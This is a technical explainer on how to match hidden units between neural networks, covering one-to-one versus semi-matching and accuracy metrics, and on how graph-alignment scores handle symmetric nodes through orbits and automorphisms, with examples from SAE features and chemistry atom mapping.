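# Interchangeable units and one-to-one matching scores for comparing neural networks

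## Matching units between two neural networks

In unit matching, researchers compare two neural networks by pairing the elements, or units, inside one with those inside the other and measuring how similar each pair is. They usually do this to find out whether the networks have learned the same features. A feature is a property of the input that a network detects, such as a curved edge in a picture or a legal phrase in a text. Engineers also match units before merging two networks into one.

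In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on the validation images, between 58.65% and 58.84%. They could have learned the same features or different ones that work equally well, so Li and colleagues had to look at the units to find out which.

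### Units and their responses

In the simplest design, each layer of a network receives a list of numbers z from the layer before and computes a new list, σ(Wz + b). W is a grid of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a function that acts on each number separately. Each number in the new list is the output of one unit, and the corresponding row of W holds that unit's incoming weights. Units between the input and the final output are called hidden units. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, a unit is a channel, which consists of one filter's responses at every position.

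The order of the units in the list is arbitrary. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) note in *Git Re-Basin* that swapping two units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, does not change the function the network computes. Unit 17 of one network therefore need not correspond to unit 17 of another, so comparing units requires matching them first.

To match units between two networks, a researcher feeds both networks the same set of inputs, say M photographs, and records each unit's output for each photograph. Those M numbers are the unit's response vector. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, arrange a layer's response vectors as a matrix with M rows and one column per unit. Because the inputs are in the same order, a column from one network can be compared entry by entry with a column from the other, even if the networks have different designs.

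The standard way to compare two response vectors is correlation, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products after each vector has been shifted to mean zero and scaled to length one. It is 1 if the two units rise and fall together, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it does not depend on scale; for example, responses of 0, 1 and 3 to three pictures correlate perfectly with responses of 0, 2 and 6. They also tried mutual information, which also detects non-linear dependence, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

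Units can also be matched without data by comparing their weights, usually by the cosine between two weight vectors (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so that 1 means the same direction). Two first-layer units with nearly equal incoming weights compute nearly the same thing. In deeper layers, a unit's incoming weights follow the order of the units in the previous layer, so comparing them makes sense only after that layer has been matched. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that matching all the layers jointly by weight is NP-hard in networks with more than two layers of weights, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. They instead improve the matching one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. Matching by response vectors avoids this problem because each layer can be matched independently.

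### One-to-one matching and semi-matching

Either measure yields a table of similarities, with a row for each unit of network A and a column for each unit of network B. Here is an invented one for two layers of three units:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| **a2** | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **a3** | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

In a one-to-one matching, each unit of A gets exactly one unit of B and no unit serves twice. Such a pairing amounts to a permutation π of B's units. Writing S(i, j) for the entry in row i and column j, the best pairing is the one that maximises

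S(1, π(1)) + S(2, π(2)) + S(3, π(3)).

This is the assignment problem, the same problem as giving each of several workers a different job. Three units in each network can be matched in six ways, with totals of 2.00, 1.95, 1.80, 1.60, 1.35 and 0.80. The best matching pairs a1 with b2, a2 with b1 and a3 with b3 (0.85 + 0.90 + 0.25). It omits the largest entry in the table, 0.95. A greedy method would start with that entry, then pair a3 with b2 (0.80), leaving a2 with b3 (0.20), for a total of 1.95.

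Trying every pairing is infeasible for real layers, since 512 units allow more than 10^1166 of them. The usual method is the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. Its running time typically grows with the cube of the number of units (*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, 2026). The algorithm assigns a number to every row and column so that no entry exceeds the sum of its row's number and its column's number. A one-to-one matching uses each row and each column once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all these numbers. The algorithm adjusts the numbers and the matching until the two totals are equal, which proves that the matching is the best possible. In the example, the row numbers can be 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25, and the column numbers 0.65, 0.55 and 0. They add up to 2.00, so no matching can have a higher total.

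When the layers differ in size, one can pad the smaller layer with dummy units, or match only as many pairs as the smaller layer has units. Khosla and Williams instead use a method they call soft matching, in which a unit's weight can be split among several counterparts.

Semi-matching drops the rule against using a unit twice. Each unit of A simply takes the largest entry in its row:

semi-matching score = average over i of max_j S(i, j).

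In the example, semi-matching pairs both a1 and a2 with b1 (0.95 and 0.90) and a3 with b2 (0.80), leaving b3 unused. The total is 2.65, compared with 2.00 for one-to-one matching. Li and colleagues point out that the semi-matching total can never be lower than the one-to-one total, because semi-matching maximises the same sum under fewer restrictions.

The total depends on the direction of matching. If we instead match each unit of B to its most correlated unit in A, the correlations are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.25, for a total of only 2.05. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) treats this asymmetry as part of the design, and as useful when one system is larger than the other, because the surplus units can stay unmatched. It also uses one set of stimuli to choose partners and another to compute the reported correlations, so a chance resemblance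 on the first set does not inflate the score.

Khosla and Williams are more wary of semi-matching. They construct two networks, X and Y, of three units each, whose semi-matching score with each other is 0, and a third network, Z, of six units. X and Y both score 1 against Z. Semi-matching from a narrow layer into a wide one tends to give a high score whatever the narrow layer contains, because the wide layer is likely to include a good match for each unit.

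### Index accuracy and similarity score

Once the units are paired, there are two easily confused measures one might report. The first, index accuracy, is the share of units paired with the correct counterpart listed in an answer key, so the correct pairs must be known beforehand. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) created a key by shuffling a network's hidden units, then asked several matching methods to undo the shuffle. They call the measure precision. The weight matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues recovered 100% of the units in every network they tried, while another method recovered only 34% on a small network. Researchers who align graphs (sets of nodes joined by links, such as social networks) call the same measure accuracy. Li and Chen (2021), in *SNAC*, define it as the share of nodes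 whose partner agrees with a benchmark mapping.

A similarity score is either the average similarity of the matched pairs or the share of pairs whose similarity is above some threshold. For the table above, one-to-one matching gives an average of 0.67, with two of the three pairs above a threshold of 0.7. Semi-matching from A to B gives an average of 0.88, with all three pairs above the threshold.

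The one-to-one matching with the highest similarity score can have an index accuracy of zero. Suppose the true partners of a1, a2 and a3 in the example were b1, b3 and b2. The best matching would get all three wrong, but its similarity score would still be 0.67, slightly above the 0.65 for the true pairs.

When two networks are trained separately, there is no correct matching to check against. Horioka and colleagues faced this problem with neural radiance fields, networks that store a three-dimensional scene in their weights. They judged each matching by averaging the weights of the two aligned networks and measuring the quality of the pictures that the averaged network produced. Weight matching and their own method had both reached 100% index accuracy on shuffled copies. On separately trained networks, weight matching scored 11.07 decibels and their method scored 14.40 (higher is better).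 The comparison covers eight synthetic scenes and a single pair of random seeds, but it shows that perfect accuracy on shuffled copies does not determine how well a method matches separately trained networks.

### Sparse autoencoder features as units

People also match the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes SAEs as a response to that problem. An SAE is a small separate model that reconstructs a network's activation vector h in two steps. An encoder computes z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), a long list of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec z + b_dec (notation from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps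 most entries of z at zero. Each feature corresponds to one column of W_dec, its decoder direction, and the SAE approximates each activation as b_dec plus a weighted sum of a few such directions. Neurons are still of interest, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's feedforward layers are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs.

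SAE features also come in no particular order. Paulo and Belrose note that shuffling an SAE's features may make its weights look very different, although it still computes the same function and contains the same features. A fair comparison should treat the original and shuffled versions as identical. They therefore run the Hungarian algorithm on the cosine similarities between the features of two SAEs, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. Gerasimov and colleagues use semi-matching, which matches each feature to its nearest counterpart by decoder cosine similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both row-wise maxima and a stricter count based on Hungarian matching.

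### What a one-to-one score might miss

In the example, a3 has a close counterpart in network B, b2, at 0.80. One-to-one matching pairs b2 with a1 and leaves a3 with b3 at 0.25. Anyone who reads only the matched pairs would conclude that B lacks a3's feature. Li and colleagues saw something similar in their image classifiers. When a unit's one-to-one partner differed from its semi-matching partner, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. They hypothesized that one network might spread its representation of human faces over six filters and the other over five. The sixth filter would then end up with an almost unrelated partner, although both networks represent faces.

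Graph alignment has a related problem. Some nodes of a graph are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves every link unchanged. Li and Chen showed that plain accuracy understates how well a method performs when it confuses such nodes with one another, and their corrected score gives credit for any node in the right interchangeable group. Hidden units can also be relabeled without changing what the network computes, which raises the question of whether a one-to-one score misses features that both networks have, and whether interchangeability is the reason. The graph correction does not automatically carry over, because it adjusts a score that requires a known correct matching, and separately trained networks don't have one.

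Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the representations of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions each and concluded that the models share a set of interpretable, universal dimensions. Their universality score averages similarities over one-to-one matchings. By contrast, *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a 2024 test on five independently trained GPT-2 language models in which only 1–5% of neurons met the threshold for being universal. These results do not contradict each other, because they concern different models and different kinds of unit, but both depend on what counts as a unit's counterpart in another model. Theorists care about universality because, if large models do learn the same mechanisms, a description of what they have in common could be simpler than a description of any one of them, as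 *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains. The paper also warns that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the metric.

Safety research has a more practical stake in this, because Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let researchers check, for example, that the model will never lie. That hope seems to assume that there is a single correct list for SAEs to find. Two SAEs trained on the same activations would undermine it by producing different lists, unless part of the difference comes from the rule that no feature can be matched more than once.

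## How graph alignment scores nodes that cannot be told apart

Network alignment tries to match each node in one graph to the corresponding node in another. The graphs might show the same people's friendships on two social networks, or the protein interactions of two species. When the true partners are known, the usual score is index accuracy. Li and Chen correct this score for nodes that cannot be told apart by anything in the graph.

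### Automorphisms and orbits

In a star graph with one centre and three leaves, each leaf has a single link, to the centre. Swapping leaf 1 with leaf 2 gives a graph with exactly the same links. Swapping leaf 1 with the centre changes the links, because leaf 1 then has three and the centre has one.

An automorphism is a permutation σ of a graph's nodes that preserves its links, so nodes u and v share a link exactly when σ(u) and σ(v) do. If the links have weights, σ must preserve those too. The star has six automorphisms, one for each order of its three leaves, including the one that moves nothing.

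The orbit of a node is the set of all the nodes that automorphisms can carry it to, including itself. The star has two orbits, the centre and the three leaves. Every node belongs to exactly one orbit, because if one automorphism carries u to v and another carries v to w, applying them in succession carries u to w. Two nodes can have the same number of links and still be in different orbits. In a path of five nodes, the second and third both have two links, but no automorphism carries one to the other, since only the third is in the middle.

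Suppose someone copies the star, shuffles the names in the copy and uses a program to align the two. The program can identify the centre because it is the only node with three links. It can only guess which leaf is which, so it will usually get some of them wrong even if it has used all the information in the links.

### Credit by orbit

Li and Chen's corrected score is called SNAC, short for symmetric nodes accuracy, and it takes three steps to compute.

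The first step is to find the orbits of each graph separately. Li and Chen use Bliss, a program that searches for automorphisms. To save time, they split a graph into its disconnected pieces, group the pieces with the same shape, and run Bliss on only one piece per group. On a co-authorship network of 18,772 researchers, this cut the running time from 1,308 seconds to 777. On an email network of 1,135 people, Bliss took about a tenth of a second without splitting.

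Next, one converts the answer key from a matching of nodes to a matching of orbits. Each orbit of the first graph is matched to the orbit of the second graph that contains the most of its nodes' correct partners. For two intact stars, all the correct partners of an orbit's nodes lie in a single orbit, so the centre's orbit is matched to the centre's orbit and the leaves' orbit to the leaves' orbit.

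Finally, one scores the matching. Write [u] for the orbit of node u, φ(u) for the partner that the method chose, and Φ for the translated answer key. Then

SNAC = the share of nodes u for which [φ(u)] = Φ([u]).

A method scores 4/4 if it pairs the centre with the centre and the leaves with the leaves, in any order. It scores 2/4 if it pairs the centre with leaf 1, leaf 1 with the centre, and the other two leaves with leaves.

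The majority vote can count a correct match as wrong when the two graphs differ. Suppose the copy of the star has lost the link between the centre and leaf 3. The copy has three orbits, since leaves 1 and 2 are interchangeable but leaf 3 stands alone. In the intact star, all three leaves form one orbit. The vote matches that orbit to the copy's orbit of leaves 1 and 2, by two votes to one. A matching identical to the answer key then has an index accuracy of 4/4 but scores 3/4 under the majority vote, because leaf 3's correct partner is outside the winning orbit. Li and Chen acknowledge that noise makes the orbits of the two graphs inconsistent. They suggest weighting the correspondences between orbits but give no formula.

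Even a slight change to a graph can create or destroy an exact symmetry, as Pidnebesna, Hartman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Computing approximate symmetries of complex networks*. They search instead for approximate automorphisms, which may break a few links, and count the broken links. In the damaged copy, exchanging leaf 2 and leaf 3 misplaces just one link. However, approximate symmetry does not sort nodes into distinct groups. Node u may be nearly interchangeable with v, and v with w, while u and w are much less alike. A score that gave credit for near-symmetry would therefore need a justified cut-off.

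### The ceiling on index accuracy

Li and Chen calculate how far index accuracy falls short. Suppose a method recognises what kind of node it is looking at with probability x. If the node's orbit has s members, the method still has to guess among them, so it picks the exact partner with probability x/s. The s nodes of the orbit together contribute s · x/s = x correct matches. With k orbits and n nodes,

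index accuracy = x · k/n.

Even a perfect method, with x = 1, has an expected index accuracy of at most k/n, the number of orbits divided by the number of nodes. For the star this is 2/4. Since SNAC equals x under the same assumptions, it should equal index accuracy times n/k, which is the average size of an orbit.

This conversion assumes that x is the same for every node. A method that always finds the centre of the star but recognises a leaf as a leaf only half the time (and may give several nodes the same partner) would have an expected index accuracy of 0.375. Multiplying that by the star's average orbit size of 2 gives 0.75, but the method's expected SNAC is 0.625. Multiplying a published accuracy by the average orbit size therefore gives only an estimate of SNAC.

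The same ceiling follows from Burnside's lemma (also called the orbit-counting lemma), which states that the number of orbits equals the average number of nodes that an automorphism leaves in place. Suppose that two graphs are identical apart from randomly shuffled names, and that a method has found a matching that preserves every link. There are as many such matchings as there are automorphisms, and each is equally likely to be the true one. The method's answer therefore differs from the truth by a random automorphism, and the nodes it gets right are the ones that this automorphism leaves in place. On the star, the automorphism that moves nothing leaves all 4 nodes in place. Three automorphisms swap two leaves and leave 2 nodes in place, and two rotate all three leaves and leave only the centre in place. The average is (4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/6 = 2 correct nodes out of 4, though any single run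 has a one-in-six chance of getting all 4 right.

No method can beat this average. In *De-anonymizability of Social Network*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who tries to identify the users of an anonymous network by aligning it with a network whose users are named. Both networks record the same hidden friendships, each with some links missing at random. They proved that the attacker's expected number of correct matches cannot exceed the number of orbits in either network.

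The proof uses matrices, but its idea can be explained with probabilities. If an orbit in the first network has s nodes, the attacker cannot distinguish them, so each is equally likely to be the true partner of any given node j in the second network. These s equal probabilities add up to at most 1, so each is at most 1/s. Whatever partners the attacker chooses for the s nodes, the expected number of correct matches is therefore at most s × 1/s = 1. The same limit applies to semi-matching, which lets several nodes share a partner.

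Symmetry limits matching more in sparse random graphs than in dense ones. For a random graph of 1,000 nodes in which each pair has a 1 in 500 chance of a link, Miao and colleagues calculate that at most about 785 nodes can be matched correctly on average. Most of the loss comes from small fragments, including roughly 135 nodes that have no links and are therefore interchangeable. The effect fades, leaving almost no symmetry in denser graphs, once the average number of links per node passes the natural logarithm of the number of nodes, which is about 7 for a graph of 1,000 nodes.

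Real networks vary a good deal. Li and Chen list the average orbit size for twelve datasets that researchers use to test alignment methods. Dividing 1 by that size gives the ceiling:

| Network | Nodes | Average orbit size | Ceiling on index accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 5,120 | 1.02 | 98% |
| Email contacts | 1,135 | 1.025 | 98% |
| Human protein interactions | 3,890 | 1.05 | 95% |
| Foursquare | 5,313 | 1.107 | 90% |
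| Karate club friendships | 34 | 1.259 | 79% |
| Co-authorship | 18,772 | 1.273 | 79% |
| Douban (offline events) | 1,118 | 1.336 | 75% |
| *C. elegans* protein interactions | 2,995 | 1.668 | 60% |

An index accuracy of 60% would be mediocre on the Twitter network but would reach the ceiling on *C. elegans*. For most of the datasets, correcting for the ceiling makes only a modest difference. The ceilings apply only to methods that use nothing but the links. A user's profile text, or a few pairs known in advance, can distinguish nodes that are interchangeable based on links alone.

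### How Li and Chen tested the score

In the simplest of their three tests, Li and Chen used no alignment method. They copied three real networks (co-authorship, protein interactions and email), shuffled a chosen share of the node labels, from none to all, and scored the result. Both SNAC and index accuracy fell by the share of labels shuffled. SNAC can therefore detect errors as well as index accuracy does, at least in large networks, where a randomly misplaced node seldom lands in its own orbit.

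Their main test used random graphs of 500, 3,000 and 5,000 nodes. These are dense enough to have very little symmetry of their own, so Li and Chen could add it in controlled amounts. They did so by cloning nodes, giving each clone the same links as the original, until the share of symmetric nodes reached 0.25. The second graph in each pair was an exact copy with shuffled labels. They then ran three alignment methods that work in different ways:

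- REGAL compares nodes by the numbers of links their neighbours have.
- IsoRank treats two nodes as similar if their neighbours are similar, and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.
- IONE learns a numerical description of each node, starting from some known pairs. Li and Chen gave it 10% of the answer key.

As the share of clones rose, index accuracy fell visibly for all three methods, while SNAC stayed level. Index accuracy multiplied by the average orbit size followed the SNAC curve, more closely in the larger graphs. This supports the formula, but cloning adds the kind of symmetry that SNAC does not penalize, and the graphs contained no noise. Under these conditions, the definition of SNAC nearly guarantees a flat curve for a method that already works well.

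In the remaining, more realistic test, Li and Chen removed links at random from real networks before shuffling the labels. SNAC was higher than index accuracy for every method, and the gap was wider in networks with larger orbits. As more links were removed, REGAL and IsoRank got sharply worse on both scores, while IONE, which uses known pairs, declined only slightly. Symmetry therefore explained only part of the low accuracy. Much of the rest was ordinary error, which a corrected score should still penalize.

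### Matchings that preserve every link

When two graphs are identical apart from the names of their nodes, a method that preserves all the links can disagree with the answer key only because of symmetry. Heimann, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Refining Network Alignment to Improve Matched Neighborhood Consistency*.

Matched neighbourhood consistency is a measure of how well a matching preserves links. For a node i matched to j, it is the number of nodes shared by two sets, the partners of i's neighbours and the neighbours of j, divided by the number of nodes in their union. It is 1 if the two sets are identical. When each link in one graph has probability p of going missing, the correct matching has an expected consistency of 1 − p, so accurate matchings tend to be consistent. A consistent matching may still be inaccurate, because the leaves of a star can be paired in any order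 and every node will have a consistency of 1.

Heimann and colleagues call two nodes structurally indistinguishable if, for every distance k, the part of the graph within k steps of one has the same shape as the part within k steps of the other. They prove that if a matching has a consistency of 1 at every node and pairs a node v with v* instead of its true counterpart v′, then v* and v′ are structurally indistinguishable. A short argument gives a slightly stronger result for one-to-one matchings. A one-to-one matching with perfect consistency preserves every link, and so does the true matching. Undoing the true matching and then applying the other one therefore relabels the second graph without changing its links. This relabelling is an automorphism that carries v′ to v*, so the two nodes share an orbit.

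Real pairs of graphs are rarely identical, but experiments on them show a similar effect. RefiNA, a procedure by Heimann and colleagues, takes the output of any alignment method and repeatedly raises the scores of pairs with consistent neighbourhoods. On the human protein network with 5% of its links removed, it raised the index accuracy of the NetAlign method from 4% to 94%. Li and Chen's orbit sizes imply that the best expected accuracy from links alone is about 95% on this network, so most of the missing 6 points are not evidence of a fault in the refined matching. On the email network, the nodes that NetAlign still misplaced after refinement had few links, and many of them had high consistency. Heimann and colleagues suspect that small neighbourhoods often look nearly the same, which makes such nodes hard to tell apart even without an exact symmetry.

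### Atom mapping in chemistry

Chemists face the same problem when they map each atom of the starting materials to an atom of the product. They treat a molecule as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. Many molecules are symmetric, so a reaction often has several equally valid atom maps, but a reference dataset records only one.

Astero and Rousu (2024), in *Learning symmetry-aware atom mapping in chemical reactions through deep graph matching*, trained a neural network, AMNet, on 15,000 reactions from US patents, holding back a fifth for testing. The version that identified symmetric atoms averaged 97.3% accuracy per reaction, compared with 83.7% for the version that did not. It got every atom correct in 66.2% of reactions, compared with 43.8% for the other version.

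The 13.6-point gap in average accuracy most likely mixes the effects of training and scoring. The 2024 paper's two accuracy figures cannot separate these effects, so the gap does not show how much plain scoring understates a method. Astero and Rousu trained two separate models. In the symmetry-aware one, they applied the groups of equivalent atoms to the model's table of match probabilities and calculated the training error from the result, so that the model would not be penalised for confusing equivalent atoms. The groups therefore changed what the model learned as well as the output that was scored. *A cross-attentive multi-task graph learning framework for chemical reaction modeling* (Astero, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, uses the groups "during both training and inference" and evaluates the atom maps by "symmetry-aware accuracy".

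AMNet may also treat too many atoms as equivalent. It groups two atoms together if they are the same element and have the same surroundings up to three bonds away. This rule makes the fifth and sixth carbons in a plain chain of twelve equivalent, although no automorphism exchanges them.

*RXNMapper-v2* (Grandjean, Raffaud and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of scoring by scoring the same predictions twice. The predictions came from an existing atom-mapping model, RXNMapper, on 13,862 reactions. The first method compared each predicted map with the reference as a string of text. The second turned both maps into labelled graphs and checked whether the graphs were the same up to a relabelling. Measured accuracy was 85.10% with the graph comparison, 4.92 percentage points (about 680 reactions) above the roughly 80.2% from the text comparison. Some of the difference comes from inconsistent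 formatting, so the part due to symmetry is somewhat smaller. It is still large enough to matter, since the paper's improved model, trained on the same data, beat the original by only 2.15 points on this test.

### Where orbit credit is too generous

Giving credit by orbit makes it easier to score well by chance. A random one-to-one matching puts a node in the right orbit with probability s/n, where s is the size of that orbit. Averaging over all nodes gives

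expected SNAC of a random matching = (sum of s² over all orbits) / n².

A random one-to-one matching of the star's nodes has an expected SNAC of (1² + 3²)/16 = 0.625, compared with an expected index accuracy of 0.25. A SNAC of 0.6 on the star would therefore be slightly worse than guessing. If every node in a graph links to every other, all the nodes form one orbit and every one-to-one matching has a SNAC of 1.

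A random matching's score depends on how orbit sizes are distributed, not just on their average. The *C. elegans* network has 2,995 nodes in about 1,796 orbits. If nearly all of those orbits have one or two members, a random matching scores about 0.06%. If one orbit has 1,200 members and all the others have one, it scores about 16%. Anyone who reports SNAC should therefore also report the chance level, or rescale the score as (SNAC − chance)/(1 − chance), which averages 0 for random matchings and is 1 for a perfect result. The rescaled score is undefined when all the nodes share one orbit, which is appropriate because every matching is then correct.

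Orbit credit also scores each node separately, so a matching can score well even if its choices do not fit together. Suppose a graph made of two separate paths, a–b–c and d–e–f, is aligned with an identical copy. The four end nodes form one orbit, and the two middle nodes, b and e, form another. A matching that swaps b and e and leaves the ends where they are puts every node in the right orbit, so its SNAC is 6/6. But it preserves none of the four links. For example, it maps the link between a and b to a and e, which are not linked.

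A stricter score measures how well the matching agrees with a single automorphism. One applies each automorphism to the answer key, counts the nodes on which the result agrees with the matching, and keeps the highest share. In the example, the automorphism that moves nothing agrees on the four ends, and no other does better, so the score is 4/6. This still seems generous for a matching that preserves no links, but the score is at least below 1. The two scores also differ when nodes can share a partner. If a semi-matching pairs all three leaves of a star with leaf 1, its SNAC score is 4/4, but its stricter score is 2/4 because the best single automorphism agrees on only the centre and one leaf. The stricter score does not correct for chance on the star, where a random one-to-one matching still averages 0.625.

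Inconsistent choices of this kind occur in real molecules. Astero and Rousu describe a reaction in which carbons 1 and 5 are equivalent, as are carbons 2 and 4. Exchanging both pairs gives a valid map, but exchanging only one implies that the reaction broke and formed extra bonds. Credit by orbit would still accept that map. The graph comparison that Grandjean and colleagues use rejects such maps because it checks the whole map at once. This all-or-nothing check works for molecules because they are small and the best models map most reactions perfectly. On a social network with thousands of nodes, nearly every matching would fail. The graded version is harder to compute, since a single hub with 20 leaves already has more than 10^18 automorphisms, too many to try one by one.

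One-to-one matching does not prevent the problem either. The program *DockRMSD* measures how far apart two poses of the same molecule are, which requires deciding which atoms correspond. The Hungarian algorithm can match atoms by the distances between them, but it ignores the bonds. In one comparison, the algorithm underestimated the distance between poses for 3,112 molecules, and in one example it "grossly overcorrected for symmetry". Researchers use the same algorithm to match hidden units by their responses. It adds up the similarities of separate pairs without checking whether the matching preserves the connections between units.

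## What permutation symmetry does and does not say about trained neurons

Any two hidden units in the same layer of a plain network can change places without affecting the network's output, because each unit keeps its own weights when it moves. This holds even if none of their weights match, unlike in a star graph, where two leaves can change places because they have the same links.

### The permutation identity

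Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), leaving out the offsets. Row i of W₁ holds the incoming weights of unit i, and column i of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying W₁ by P reorders its rows, and multiplying W₂ by the transpose Pᵀ reorders its columns in the same way. As Lim, Maron and colleagues note in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023), the reordered weights compute the same function for every input x:

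W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The first step works because σ acts on each number separately, so reordering the list before or after applying σ gives the same result. The second works because Pᵀ undoes P.

In a deeper network, each hidden layer has its own permutation. For a weight matrix between two hidden layers, one layer's permutation reorders the rows and the other's reorders the columns (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026, *CrossGMN*). The input and output units stay in place because each position has a specific meaning, such as a pixel or a class. Permutation is one of several parameter symmetries, which Zhao (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, defines as transformations of the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. Another symmetry applies to units that use relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights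 and offset and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the output.

### Symmetry of the wiring and symmetry of the trained weights

Lim and colleagues wanted to build networks that take the weights of other networks as input, for example to predict how accurate those networks are. They needed to know which relabellings are harmless in designs more complicated than a stack of plain layers. They therefore drew each network as a directed graph with a node for every unit and an edge for every connection, and defined a *neural DAG automorphism* (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph). This is a permutation φ of the nodes that satisfies three conditions:

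- There is an edge between two nodes exactly when there is one between the nodes φ sends them to.
- Every input, output and offset node stays where it is.
- If the design forces two weights to be equal, as a convolution does, it also forces the weights in their new positions to be equal.

None of these conditions mentions the trained values of the weights. A neural DAG automorphism preserves the wiring diagram, and the weights travel with the units. If θ(i, j) is the weight on the connection from unit j to unit i, the relabelled network has weights Φ(θ), where

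Φ(θ)(φ(i), φ(j)) = θ(i, j).

Proposition 1 of the 2023 paper states that the networks with weights θ and Φ(θ) compute the same function. Lim and colleagues also prove that, in a plain fully connected network, the neural DAG automorphisms are exactly the permutations of hidden units within their layers.

Each hidden layer of a plain network is therefore a single orbit under the symmetries of the wiring diagram. With these orbits, Li and Chen's corrected accuracy would be 100% for every one-to-one matching of two layers, including a random one. The wiring diagram contains nothing the network has learned, so we cannot use its symmetries to distinguish a good match from a bad one.

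An automorphism of the trained network has to meet a stricter condition. It must hold the weights fixed, so that θ(φ(i), φ(j)) = θ(i, j) for every connection, or in short Φ(θ) = θ. The following network shows the difference:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 relu(x₁) + 3 relu(x₂).

The network f(x₁, x₂) = 2 relu(x₁) + 3 relu(x₂) has two hidden units, with outgoing weights 2 and 3. Relabelling the units reorders the terms but leaves the function unchanged. Exchanging only the outgoing weights gives 3 relu(x₁) + 2 relu(x₂), which changes f(1, 0) from 2 to 3. The identity and the exchange of the hidden units are both automorphisms of the wiring diagram. Only the identity is an automorphism of the trained network, so each hidden unit is alone in its orbit.

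Real trained networks seem to be similar. Weight matching recovered every unit in Horioka and colleagues' shuffled copies. The ceiling on index accuracy would have made this very unlikely if many of the units were interchangeable even with the weights held fixed.

### Three grades of equivalence

Two hidden units in the same layer can be equivalent in a weaker or a stronger sense:

| Relation between the two units | Example | Effect of exchanging only their outgoing weights |
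|---|---|---|
| Their labels can be exchanged | 2 relu(x₁) + 3 relu(x₂) | The function changes |
| They have the same responses | 2 relu(x₁) + 3 relu(x₁) | The weights change but the function does not |
| They have the same responses and the same outgoing weights | 2 relu(x₁) + 2 relu(x₁) | Nothing changes |

The hidden units of a plain layer can be relabeled in any order without changing what the network computes. Units that respond identically to every input are duplicates, and duplication is the relation that matters when researchers match units by their responses.

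Duplicate units need not share an orbit. In 2 relu(x₁) + 3 relu(x₁), exchanging the units would swap their outgoing weights of 2 and 3, so the exchange is not an automorphism of the trained network. Yet the output depends only on the sum of the weights, so weights of 7 and −2, or a single unit with a weight of 5, would produce the same output. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, call such a set of copies a duplicate group. A score that gave credit only within orbits would treat these two units as different, although both compute relu(x₁).

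A looser kind of graph symmetry comes closer to what is needed. In *M-Fibration Theory with Applications to Weighted Graphs*, Boldi, Velarde and Makse (2026) group nodes so that any two nodes in a group receive the same total weight from each group. They start with all the nodes in one group and keep splitting until every group meets this condition. For neural networks, they keep each input and output unit in its own group. They don't compare outgoing weights, so the units with outgoing weights of 2 and 3 end up in the same group. Merging a group means adding up its members' outgoing weights.

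Even this grouping can miss duplicates, because different weights can produce the same responses. Suppose one layer contains the units u = relu(x₁) and v = relu(−x₁), and the next layer contains relu(u − v) and relu(u). Since u − v always equals x₁, both units in the next layer compute relu(x₁). But their weights from v are different (−1 and 0), and u and v are not duplicates. Comparing the two units' responses would reveal the match, but only for the inputs tested.

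### Units in one orbit respond identically

If the automorphisms of a trained network leave each input in place, units in the same orbit are duplicates. Let h_i(x) be the response of unit i to input x, and let φ be one of these automorphisms. The proof goes through the layers in order to show that h_φ(i)(x) = h_i(x) for every unit i and every x.

The claim holds for the input and offset nodes because φ does not move them. Now suppose it holds for every node in the layers before unit i. The response of unit φ(i) is σ applied to a weighted sum over the nodes that feed into it. Because φ preserves the connections, each of these nodes is φ(j) for exactly one node j that feeds into i. Therefore

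h_φ(i)(x) = σ( Σ_j θ(φ(i), φ(j)) h_φ(j)(x) )
= σ( Σ_j θ(i, j) h_j(x) )
= h_i(x).

The second line uses the assumptions that φ preserves the weights and that each earlier node responds in the same way as the node φ sends it to. The claim then holds for the next layer and, by induction, for every layer up to the output. Lim and colleagues use the same induction to prove their Proposition 1, and setting Φ(θ) = θ in their argument gives this result.

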